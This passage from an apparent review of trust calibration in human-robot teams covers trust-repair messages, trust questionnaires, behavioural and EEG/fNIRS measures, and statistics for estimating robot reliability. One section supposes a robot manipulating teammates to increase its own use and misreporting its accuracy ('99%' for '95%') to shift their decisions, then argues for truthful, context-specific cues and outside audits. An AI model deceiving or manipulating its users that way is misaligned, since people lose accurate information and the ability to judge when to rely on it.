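Perkins and colleagues suggest recognising such cases by comparing a person's behaviour with the trust that the robot's record and earlier cues would predict. If the person still doesn't rely on the robot after it has tried to repair trust, something other than distrust may be the cause. The researchers haven't tested this rule, and it could easily give the wrong answer. For example, a person may reject an apology from a robot that keeps failing because they have noticed the failures, not because they are frustrated.

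In their preliminary experiment, people played an online search-and-rescue game, deciding in each of ten rounds whether to accept a robot's findings before seeing its score for that round. One robot always gained points and another always lost them. After the third round, the successful robot began predicting that it would fail, while the failing one apologised and promised to improve.

| | Successful robot | Failing robot |
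|---|---|---|
| Message after round 3 | It won't be able to identify targets accurately next round | It is sorry and will do better next round |
| People accepting its findings before the message | 23 | 10 |
| People accepting its findings after the message | 13 | 18 |
| Its score in round 4 | +300 | −100 |

In the study by Perkins and colleagues, the messages made people less willing to use a good robot and more willing to use a bad one. They conclude that cues can shift trust in the intended direction regardless of performance, but both shifts were in the wrong direction for calibrating trust. The effect was short-lived, as people began to ignore the messages after about two rounds.

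### Whether managing trust is manipulation

A robot that can raise trust by apologizing could use apologies to influence its teammates for its own goals. A manufacturer might want people to use its robots more, and a planner rewarded for finished tasks might learn that teammates interfere less when reassured. If the scout earned a point for each accepted label, it would earn more by talking the patrol out of checking in grass, even though this would raise the patrol's average loss from 1 to 2. Perkins and colleagues' results show that such persuasion can work, at least for a round or two.

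One reply is that silence also affects trust. A teammate who trusts the scout at 88% everywhere will keep overtrusting it in grass if the scout says nothing, so removing the messages doesn't stop a designer from influencing people. This is a good answer to the claim that all trust management is wrong, but it doesn't justify any particular message.

Changing the robot's goal helps more. Lee and colleagues' planner gets no extra reward for trust above the robot's real ability, and the scout could similarly aim to reduce the patrol's total costs instead of trying to be used more. But a robot that shares its team's goal can still have a reason to lie. Suppose a sceptical teammate takes 18 points off every figure the scout reports. On a road, an honest "95%" leaves their trust at 77%, below the threshold, so they check needlessly. A false "99%" would raise it to 81%, above the threshold, and save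 the patrol 0.75 per crossing.

Restricting cues to true statements rules this out. It would also have ruled out both messages in the table above, since the failing robot did not do better and the successful one did not fail. The sceptical teammate will keep making unnecessary checks until experience changes their mind, but that seems acceptable, because a teammate who discovers one false figure has reason to doubt all the robot's other cues, including its warnings about grass.

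A true statement can still mislead if it describes a different context. At the edge of the grass, for example, the scout could truthfully report that 76 of its last 80 road labels were right. The rule therefore has to require the robot to report its accuracy in the present context, whether that figure is high or low. Even then, the scout can still report the wrong figure if it misreads the terrain.

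Outsiders can check whether a robot is biased towards encouraging reliance. Webb and Hunt propose reviewing each mission afterwards and simulating what would have happened if the robots had acted differently to influence trust. Reviewers could also compare how often a robot spoke up when people trusted it too little and when they trusted it too much. A scout that reassured the patrol on roads but stayed quiet in grass would be promoting its own use, even if everything it said were true.

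Teammates can also learn the rules for cues before the mission. Okamura and Yamada's written message would probably still work on people who knew it appeared when they relied on the drone too much, because overreliance is a good reason to look again. But an apology designed only to restore reliance would probably lose its effect once people knew its purpose.

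## Measuring trust by questionnaire, behaviour and body signals

A robot needs an estimate of a teammate's trust to decide when to warn or reassure them, and researchers need one to tell whether the warning worked. Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers ask people about it, infer it from their behaviour, or look for signs of it in the brain and body. These methods often disagree, partly because they measure different things.

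### What the questionnaires ask

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automated Systems scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales lists the statements, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject of the statements | What people rate |
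|---|---|
| Performance | Whether the system is dependable, and whether it is reliable |
| Moral qualities | Whether it is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way, or has integrity |
| Consequences | Whether its action will cause harm, and whether it provides security |
| The person's own attitude | Whether they are confident in it, wary of it, suspicious of it, familiar with it, or able to trust it |

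Only two of the 12 statements directly concern performance. Suppose a teammate learns that the scout does badly in tall grass and lowers both of those ratings by 3 points, but has no reason to call the robot deceptive. Their average score drops by only half a point. If their familiarity rating also rises from 1 to 7 over the same month, it offsets that drop and the average doesn't change.

Kristin Schaefer, who led the 2019 survey of the Army alliance's work on context, designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) specifically for robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do various things, such as function successfully, follow directions or malfunction. Researchers reverse the scores for negative items, so "malfunctions 10% of the time" counts as 90%, and then average the answers. The full version has 40 items, including a few about moral behaviour, such as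 telling the truth. The short version has 14 items, nearly all about performance and communication.

A percentage on this scale is an average of answers to different questions, not a success rate. For example, a teammate might expect the scout to function successfully 60% of the time in grass, follow directions 95% of the time and communicate 100% of the time, which averages 85%.

Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates the performance and moral aspects of trust. Webb and Hunt note that the performance aspects dominate research on automation, while the moral aspects are more common in research on trust between people. In the current version of the questionnaire, people rate how well words describe the robot, and the researcher averages the ratings for each group of words separately. Two groups, reliable and competent, concern performance. The other three, ethical,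 transparent and benevolent, concern moral qualities. People can also mark a word as not fitting the robot, which is useful because a soldier may not know what it would mean for a scout robot to be benevolent.

### Trust and distrust as separate scores

Five of Jian and colleagues' statements are negative and seven are positive. Because people who scored high on one set tended to score low on the other, Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Some researchers therefore reverse the negative ratings (a 2 becomes a 6) and average all 12. Others report separate averages for trust and distrust. The choice can hide or reveal a large difference between two people:

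| | Trust (7 items) | Distrust (5 items) | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New teammate, who has barely seen the scout work | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Experienced teammate, confident on roads and wary in grass | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

A study that published only the single score would report that these two people trust the scout equally.

The largest test of the scale supports scoring trust and distrust separately. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with a self-driving car or a chatbot that behaved in either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way. The scale reached somewhat acceptable quality only after the researchers removed some items and treated trust and distrust as two factors. Spain and colleagues had also found two factors when they validated the scale in the context of automation in 2008. A newer eight-item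 scale by Hoffman and colleagues performed well in the 2024 test.

The two factors may not reflect two separate attitudes. All the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively, so people who respond differently to negative wording could produce some of the same pattern. The participants also only watched the AI and had nothing to lose if it failed, whereas a patrol makes itself vulnerable when it trusts a robot.

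The scale's development is another reason for caution. In the George Mason database, the original paper is rated as meeting 6 of 13 criteria for good scale development. Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the final scale consists of full statements, and it is unclear whether they tested those. Their paper also doesn't define trust.

### Comparing scores between studies

Researchers often change the wording too. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even a small change like this matters because the name of a technology affects how people judge it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used the Jian scale, points out that such changes can easily undermine a validated questionnaire.

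Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the scale, in its original wording, is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 may therefore reflect less trust than it seems to.

These problems matter most when comparing studies. If one team scores the scout at 4.8 and another scores a different robot at 5.3, the gap could come from the robots, the wording or the scoring. Comparisons within a study are safer because both groups answered the same questions. But separate scores for confidence and wariness still matter, since a message that raised both might leave a single combined score unchanged.

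Even a well-designed questionnaire would be hard to use on patrol. Webb and Hunt leave pop-up surveys out of their framework for high-risk missions because they would be unwelcome. They also describe research by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues in which people understood the same survey words differently and found some questions ambiguous.

### What behaviour can and can't reveal

Researchers can instead record what people do. They count how often a person hands the robot a task, follows its recommendation, checks its work or takes over, and time how quickly the person responds to an alert. They can measure the influence of the robot's advice by asking for the person's answer before and after showing the advice. This separates people who changed their minds from those who already agreed.

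However, behaviour can change when trust does not. Suppose a teammate believes that the scout's labels in a patch of grass are right 75% of the time. Checking a label adds 1 unit of time or risk, and acting on a wrong one adds 5. The teammate's trust remains at 75% in every row below.

| Change | Expected cost of relying | Expected cost of checking | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1 | Checks |
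| Workload: a check now costs 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Relies |
| Stakes: a mistake now costs only 3 | 0.75 | 1 | Relies |
| Self-confidence: they expect to catch only half the mistakes | 1.25 | 1.63 | Relies |
| Orders: the patrol must keep moving | 1.25 | Not allowed | Relies |

A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that trust had risen in four different ways.

Reported trust can also change without a clear change in behaviour. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), 19 pairs of students worked with a software agent that placed 12 crime-prevention resources on a city map in each round. When the agent was less reliable, the students reported significantly less trust in it, but they accepted only about 0.3 fewer of its 12 placements, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).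 Each student's human partner could also move the placements, so one student's decisions may be a weak sign of that student's trust.

### Army aviators and the gap between trust and use

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared three measures of trust in 17 active-duty US Army aviators. A six-item questionnaire measured their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). They then completed four simulated trials of about five minutes each, and after each one rated their trust in the automation they had just used (state trust) on the Jian scale. The software recorded when they switched on the automation unprompted, when they did so after a prompt, and how long they left it on.

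During each trial, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. Automation could help with all four tasks, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust (p = 0.047), but neither kind of trust significantly predicted any of the three measures of automation use. Reliability didn't either, as aviators used the automation at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

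The task made a large difference. The chart of results shows how often aviators switched the automation on without a prompt:

| Task | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 87% |
| Tracking | 75% |
| Communications | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 35% |

Aviators reported a higher average workload when they followed a prompt (20.8) than when they didn't (15.9). They may have accepted help because they were busy, regardless of what they thought of the automation.

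The study is good evidence that task and workload affect use of the automation, but weaker evidence that trust has no effect. With a sample of 17, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. Another limitation is that the trust questionnaire covered the automation as a whole. An aviator might trust it to track a target but not to handle the radio, and a single score would then be a poor predictor of whether they use it for either task.

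The aviators used the automation similarly at both levels of reliability, which is hard to interpret. Ranes and colleagues approximated 70% and 90% reliability by changing how quickly and accurately the automation responded, and the aviators may not have noticed the difference. The researchers suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. They don't report whether the aviators trusted the more reliable automation more, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

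Ranes and colleagues conclude that researchers should go beyond questionnaires and measure behaviour. That makes sense for predicting whether aviators will use automation. But if workload and the type of task drive use, use is also a poor measure of trust.

### Moving in step with a robot

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changes in how people move while working with robots could give early warning that their trust is falling. In the experiment, 22 people worked with two mobile robots, which stopped responding to half of the participants for three minutes.

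The researchers tracked everyone's position with ultrasound beacons. Whenever a person was within 2 metres of a robot, they used cross-approximate entropy to compare the patterns in the person's and the robot's speeds. The lower the value, the more similarly the two sped up and slowed down.

After the mission, average trust on Schaefer's 14-item scale was 60.5% among people who had lost contact with the robots and 81.1% among the others, a significant difference. The difference partly reflects the scale's content, since some items concern whether a robot communicates or is unresponsive.

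In the group that lost contact, people whose movements became less synchronised with the blue robot also tended to lose more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red robot was weaker and not significant (−0.42, p = 0.23). In the group with full communication, the correlation was not significant for either robot.

This result is interesting, but it does not yet make synchrony a usable measure of trust. Tracking data was available for only about ten people in each group. If synchrony had no connection with trust, four independent tests would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. Webb and colleagues also suggest that people may have found it hard to get back into a rhythm after the interruption. Experimenters steered both robots by remote control, so their driving could also have affected synchrony.

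Distance was even harder to interpret. People stayed closer to the blue robot, apparently because it started off in the direction their training had led them to go. Fourteen of the 22 said they chose which robot to call mainly by distance. A researcher could easily have mistaken this closeness for greater trust in the blue robot, although the two robots were almost identical.

Counting requests for help would also have been misleading. People who lost contact sent the two robots about 35 messages on average, compared with 12 in the other group, presumably because they called again when they got no answer.

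### Brain signals

A brain or body measure could track trust continuously without interrupting the mission. But a model that estimates trust from these signals has to be trained on examples labelled using people's reports or behaviour, so it inherits the problems of whichever is used.

In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict people's own reports of trust. Ten students wore caps with 62 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG) while they supervised a simulated robot arm. The arm put coloured cubes in the right places either 90% or 30% of the time, and the students moved a slider between 0 and 1 whenever their trust changed.

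The researchers built separate models for each student. Some used the strength of the signals in different brain regions, while others used how closely signals from different regions were synchronised. With the best-performing set of regions, the synchronisation models had smaller errors for all ten students.

The improvement varied from almost nothing to 0.52 on the slider's scale. But for the student with the 0.52 improvement, the signal-strength model had an error of more than 0.52, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. For four of the other students, the published differences and percentages imply errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. Guo and Yang's model, which used no brain data, had a typical error of 0.072 on the same range. The tasks were different, so the errors aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that researchers still have to show that brain signals add useful information.

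Bales and colleagues tested each model on reports it hadn't trained on, but these came from the same student and session as the training reports. Because the researchers divided the data at random, a test report could come only moments after a training report, so the models might perform worse on another day. The researchers didn't test the models on new people or tasks. They expect EEG to carry over between tasks better than behaviour does, which is plausible but untested here.

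Eloy and colleagues looked instead for signs of a decision. Their students wore caps that used infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, a technique called functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). The researchers compared the 15 seconds before a student moved something the agent had placed with similar periods in which the student left a placement alone.

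Under some conditions, a brain area that people use to judge others' intentions was more active before participants rejected a placement. The paper describes prediction from such data as feasible, but the researchers compared only group averages. Two averages can differ clearly even when individual readings overlap too much to predict anyone's next decision. Four brain regions, two blood signals and four conditions also allow about 32 comparisons, and one or two would probably appear significant by chance.

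Eloy and colleagues cite better evidence that such a measure can work on new people. In an earlier fNIRS experiment by Hirshfield and colleagues, a model detected suspicion with an average accuracy of 76% in participants whose data it hadn't trained on. But those participants were judging information from another person, in a single task. Suspicion of a person's motives may not produce the same brain activity as a soldier's doubt about whether a robot can see a ditch.

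### Gaze, heart rate and sweat

Gaze is easier to record than brain activity. Webb and Hunt list several possible signs of trust: how long people look at something, where they look, and how wide their pupils and eyes are. They give no accuracy figures, and some of the signs are ambiguous. For example, they say people may look at something for longer when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain. A teammate staring at the scout's display might distrust the label, or might be trying to read it in bright sunlight.

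Heart rate and sweating have a similar problem. Webb and Hunt cite Waytz and colleagues, who proposed in a 2014 study that people who trust a machine more have a smaller rise in heart rate when it is involved in an accident. But on patrol, a soldier's heart rate may rise because of a steep hill or gunfire. Ranes and colleagues recorded the aviators' heart activity and eye movements but didn't use them to measure trust, because such signals are closer to a measure of stress.

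To show that a body signal measures trust in the robot scout, researchers would have to vary trust and stress separately. They could tell some soldiers about the robot's past failures and give others a heavier workload, then check whether a model using the signal could distinguish the two groups. Training the model on some soldiers on roads and testing it on different soldiers in tall grass would show whether it works for new people and terrain.

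## Measuring the robot's reliability in each context

To judge whether a teammate trusts the scout too much in tall grass, researchers need both the teammate's trust score and the scout's reliability there. The earlier examples assumed that the scout was 95% reliable on roads and 60% reliable in grass. On a real patrol, someone would have to measure these figures by collecting the scout's labels and checking each one against what was on the ground.

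### Task, context, standard and number of trials

A reliability figure means little when stated without its task, context, standard of success and number of trials. Tests of learned policies (trained programs that turn camera images into robot movements) show how much the figure can depend on each of these.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot clean up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, but the same policy succeeded in 28% of 50 trials with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

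Standards for success vary just as much. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on controlling robot hands. In one, a grasp is successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while in another, half a second in simulation is enough. A third reports results under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate for the same runs can differ by nearly 20 percentage points between them.

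Even a time limit can affect a robot's measured reliability. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, found that robots at the Toyota Research Institute turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to stop the real ones. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real runs, their success rate was similarly low. Likewise, labeling the stretch correctly before the patrol arrives is a different standard for the scout from labeling it correctly with no deadline.

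Many papers leave out the number of trials. Abuelsamen found it in only 70 of the 113, and where papers gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was 10. (These counts may be slightly low, because Abuelsamen took notes with a language model's help and could have missed some figures.)

### The Wilson interval

Suppose the scout labels 12 of 20 grass stretches correctly. The best single estimate of its reliability on grass is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, but it could easily get 10 or 14 right on another 20 stretches.

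The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true reliabilities that fit the result reasonably well. If p̂ is the observed share of successes and n is the number of trials, the 95% interval includes every reliability p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The right-hand side is the largest gap that chance would usually produce. A true reliability of 78% just passes, because it is 18 points from the observed 60% and the limit is also about 18. A reliability of 80% fails, with a gap of 20 points and a limit of 17.5. Solving for the two ends gives the usual formula, with z = 1.96:

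(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When the robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its reliability runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true reliability.

| Right labels | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
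| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–69% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56–64% |

If the robot is right in 60% of trials and a teammate's trust rating is 0.75, the rating is 15 points above the robot's observed reliability. Even taking the rating at face value, 20 trials are too few to conclude that the teammate overtrusts the robot, because its true reliability could be 0.75. Fifty trials with the same success rate would be enough to conclude this.

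The 20 grass crossings are enough to show that the teammate who trusts the scout at 88% everywhere trusts it too much on grass. The 80 road crossings, with 76 correct labels, give an interval of 87.8% to 98.0%. That interval just includes 88%, so the data don't quite show that 88% is too low on roads.

Published robot tests have similarly wide intervals. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, which gives an interval of 66% to 93% for its success rate. *DynamicManip* (2026) ran 100 simulated trials per setting and still reports intervals as wide as 45% to 64%. Abuelsamen calculates that it takes about 100 trials to guarantee a margin of at most 10 percentage points either way.

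The interval accounts only for chance variation between trials. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports that a real robot succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, with the same interval as the scout's, but notes that this result comes from the best of three saved versions of the policy. Even if all three versions were 60% reliable, the best of three 20-trial results would average about 69%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty crossings of one meadow with a single hidden ditch are closer to one trial than to 20. Abuelsamen similarly argues that to show a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, researchers need many different objects, not just many attempts with a few. The patrol should therefore test the scout in many different meadows.

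### When the robot has not failed yet

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the scout's true failure rate is f, its chance of having no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, f could still be as high as about 3/n.

A scout that completes 30 road crossings without a failure could still fail about 10% of the time. A scout that is 95% reliable has a 21% chance of completing all 30 without a failure.

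In the earlier example with civilians nearby, relying on the scout made sense only if it was more than 98% reliable. The patrol would need about 150 crossings without a failure to show this, and about 300 to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

### How the mix of contexts changes the average

Combining contexts gives a larger sample, but the average then depends on where the robot worked. If half the scout's crossings are in grass instead of one in five, its average falls from 88% to 77.5% even though the robot hasn't changed. If the patrol learns to keep the scout out of the grass, the average will rise to 95%, which could be mistaken for a software improvement.

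In a test of this kind from Snyder and colleagues' 2025 paper, Octo, an openly available robot policy, had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. It succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when each scene had a 20% chance of containing distracting objects, and in 59% of another 100 when the chance was 40%. If the frequency of distracting objects explained the whole gap, Octo would succeed in about 77% of trials without them and 32% with them.

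However, the gap may be due to chance. Snyder and colleagues couldn't establish a difference with 100 trials per condition, and calculated that they would need a limit of about 500 if the true rates were 68% and 59%. Testing scenes with and without distracting objects separately would probably take far fewer trials, since a 45-point gap is easier to detect than a 9-point one. Their method needed only 8 to 13 trials per condition in the spill test, where the gap was 52 points.

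### Comparing two versions with few trials

After a software update, researchers also need to test whether the new version is better than the old one. In an ordinary test, researchers choose the number of trials beforehand and analyse the results once. If they check after every trial and stop when the new version is ahead, they will too often mistake luck for improvement.

STEP, the method in Snyder and colleagues' 2025 paper, lets researchers stop a test early without this problem. After each pair of trials, they look up each version's success count and the number of trials so far in a precomputed rule, then either declare one version better or continue testing. The rule spreads a fixed risk of a false result, such as 5%, over the longest test they are willing to run.

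Two versions of a towel-folding policy from the same training run succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen beforehand.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit. A robot that completes 90% of a task is better than one that never moves, although a pass-or-fail test gives both 0%. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

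new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new version's score − old version's score))

Each version's score and ξ are between 0 and 1, and the method sets ξ before each pair. If ξ is 0.5 and the versions score 0.9 and 0.4, the evidence is multiplied by 1.25. Fourteen such results in a row would take it past 20, the stopping point for a 5% risk of error. If the new version is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

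Snyder and colleagues applied both methods to real-robot results from the TRI LBM Team. N-SCORE with partial credit would have needed 286 of the 500 planned trials, compared with 376 for STEP. Partial credit is useful for checking whether an update helped, but it doesn't measure reliability as defined here. A scout that crosses nine-tenths of a meadow before falling into a ditch gets a high score even though it failed to cross. Comparing reliability with trust still requires the share of full successes.

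Careful evaluation takes a lot of work. The TRI LBM Team analysed 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The people running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing, and they matched each starting scene to a reference image. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because their tests are too small.

Reviewers also rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. Scoring mistakes at this rate hardly matter for a robot that fails 40% of the time, but they could outnumber the real failures of one that fails 1% of the time.

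### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials take few resources, but their results can be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They recreate each real trial in the simulator and compare the results. In its simplest form, the estimate is

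average of the extra simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

Suppose the scout succeeds in 75% of 1,000 simulated grass crossings. In 20 paired crossings, it succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality, a gap of 20 percentage points. The estimate of its real success rate is then 75% − 20% = 55%. The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the 75% and the gap.

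In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues could run 20–25% fewer real trials and still get similarly narrow intervals. The method helps only if simulated results predict real ones well, and the paper includes a case where the gap between them was too large for simulation to help. For the scout, the simulated grass would have to hide ditches roughly as real grass does.

### Why patrol records can mislead

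A patrol could also estimate reliability from its own records, but its members will often step in before the robot can fail. Suppose the scout starts driving itself across 20 stretches of grass. The teammate takes over on 8 of them, and the scout completes 9 of the other 12.

| Treatment of the 8 takeovers | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| Count them all as failures | 9 of 20, or 45% |
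| Count them all as successes | 17 of 20, or 85% |

The true share for these 20 crossings lies between 45% and 85%, before allowing for chance. Leaving out the takeovers probably overstates the robot's reliability, because a sensible teammate takes over where trouble seems likely. The estimate also depends on trust, since a teammate who trusts the robot too little takes over more often and learns less about what it can do.

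Labels have a similar problem. If the scout labels a path "blocked" and the patrol goes around, nobody learns whether the label was right. The patrol can find out by inspecting a random sample of the labelled stretches, including those it avoided. Driving is harder to check because the robot's attempt ends when the teammate takes the controls. Trials on a safe training ground, where nobody intervenes, would give a better estimate of its reliability.

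Software updates make old records less useful. Pooling 50 trials of each towel-folding policy would give 74%, which is not accurate for either version. An update can also improve performance overall but worsen it in one context. The TRI LBM Team found that policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one generally beat policies trained on that task alone. But on a simulated task of turning over a cup, the fine-tuned policy did substantially worse, succeeding in only 33.5% of trials. In 89 of the 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. The patrol should therefore retest the scout in every important context after an update.

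Rare contexts provide few trials. If 1 crossing in 100 is through a marsh, the patrol will need about 10,000 crossings to collect 100 marsh trials. It would be more practical to take the scout to several marshes and test it there.

A single success rate also treats all failures as equal. Two scouts could each get 8 of 20 grass labels wrong, one by calling clear stretches blocked and the other by calling ditches passable. Both would be 60% reliable, but the first scout's errors would cause detours, while the second's could injure someone. Researchers should report serious failures separately, although small samples can't measure their rate precisely. Even if none of the 20 labels leads to an injury, the true rate of such failures could be as high as about 15%.

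### Reliability fixed by the experimenter

Many laboratory studies of trust avoid these problems because the experimenter decides in advance when the machine will fail. Okamura and Yamada, for example, set the reliability of their drone's automatic inspection for each kind of weather. Researchers can also know what the machine would have done on trials where a participant took over.

Participants may see different performance even when the robot's reliability setting is the same. If a simulated robot has a 70% chance of being right on each trial, a person who watches 20 trials could easily see 11 to 17 successes. Someone who sees 17 and reports 85% trust has judged the evidence accurately, even though their trust is 15 points above the setting. Researchers can account for this by showing everyone the same number of errors or by recording what each person saw.

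The known reliability is also scripted rather than measured on a real robot. An experimenter can make a simulated scout fail in tall grass because the real robot's designers expect it to fail there. Only tests with the real scout would reveal failures in conditions nobody thought to include, such as a wet road at sunset.

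## Comparing trust with reliability

Suppose a teammate's average answer on a trust questionnaire is 5 out of 7, and the robot scout's labels are right 60% of the time in tall grass. These figures don't show whether the teammate trusts the robot too much, because 5 out of 7 is not a probability. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while 5 is 67% of the way from 1, the lowest answer, to 7. Both conversions assume that every step on the scale represents the same change in reliability, and nothing in the questionnaires justifies this.

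Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers and concluded that researchers can't compare trust with capability directly, because neither is directly observable and each has its own scale.

Some studies measure trust without comparing it with reliability. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a 2020 study of weather hazards in flight, people rated a decision tool on the usual 12-item trust scale, and the researchers interpreted high totals as overtrust and low totals as distrust. But a high total might be right for a tool that is nearly always correct.

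*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for calibrating trust while an AI system is running, estimates the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, then subtracts the second from the first. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, the software treats it as overtrust or undertrust and displays a warning. Designers can lower the threshold where the risks are higher.

Subtracting a robot's reliability from a teammate's trust only makes sense if both are measured on the same scale, and the reliability figure is an estimate. If a scout robot mistakes tall grass for a road, its software will estimate its reliability at 95%. A teammate whose trust is correctly at 60% will then seem to undertrust the robot by 35 points, and the resulting warning will encourage them to trust it too much.

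### Asking for a percentage

Researchers can avoid the conversion by asking, "Of the next 10 labels in this grass, how many will be right?" An answer of 9, or 90%, can be compared directly with a reliability of 60%.

An expected success rate is only a belief, and trust involves more than belief. Two teammates could both expect the robot to get 6 out of 10 labels right, while only one is comfortable letting it lead.

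In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that rely on overall trust ratings without linking them to evidence of performance. A percentage question provides that link, because researchers can compare each answer with the scout's record. They can also ask a separate question about trust, but people who don't distinguish trust from reliability will give similar answers to both.

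People may also use percentages badly. In 1994, Baranski and Petrusic found that people were underconfident in their perceptual judgments when these were easy and overconfident when they were hard. If people judge robots the same way, they will appear to undertrust the scout on roads and overtrust it in grass, even if they have noticed every success and failure. Researchers could test for this by asking the same people to estimate another frequency they have observed, such as how often a light came on.

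### Signed error, absolute error and resolution

Once trust is expressed as a percentage, three scores describe how well it matches reliability. In the formulas below, w is the share of crossings in each context, and the sums run over all contexts.

signed error = Σ w × (trust − reliability)

absolute error = Σ w × |trust − reliability|

resolution = Σ w × (trust − average trust) × (reliability − average reliability) ÷ Σ w × (reliability − average reliability)²

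The signed error shows whether trust is too high or too low on average, and the absolute error shows how far it is from reliability. Resolution is the slope of trust on reliability. With only two contexts, it is the change in trust divided by the change in reliability. A slope of 1 means trust changes by as much as reliability does.

For the teammate who trusts the scout at 88% everywhere:

signed error = 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.95) + 0.2 × (0.88 − 0.60) = −0.056 + 0.056 = 0

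absolute error = 0.056 + 0.056 = 0.112

resolution = (0.88 − 0.88) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 0

A study that reported only the signed error would find this teammate perfectly calibrated. The table compares them with four others.

| Teammate | Trust on roads | Trust in grass | Signed error | Absolute error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts equally everywhere | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Adjusts too little | 85% | 75% | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
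| Adjusts correctly but trusts too little | 75% | 40% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Adjusts too much | 98% | 28% | −0.04 | 0.088 | 2 |
| Matches reliability | 95% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single score identifies the best-calibrated teammate. A teammate can have a signed error of 0 or a slope of 1 and still make large errors. An absolute error of 0 guarantees that trust matches reliability, but a larger absolute error doesn't show what went wrong. The first two teammates have nearly the same absolute error, but only the second adjusts to the grass.

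The scores also depend on the mission. If half the crossings were in grass, the teammate with 88% everywhere would have a signed error of +0.105 and an absolute error of 0.175, even though their trust had not changed.

Researchers have to calculate each person's absolute error before averaging. If one teammate trusts the scout at 90% in grass and another at 30%, their average trust of 60% equals the scout's reliability there, but each of them is off by 30 points.

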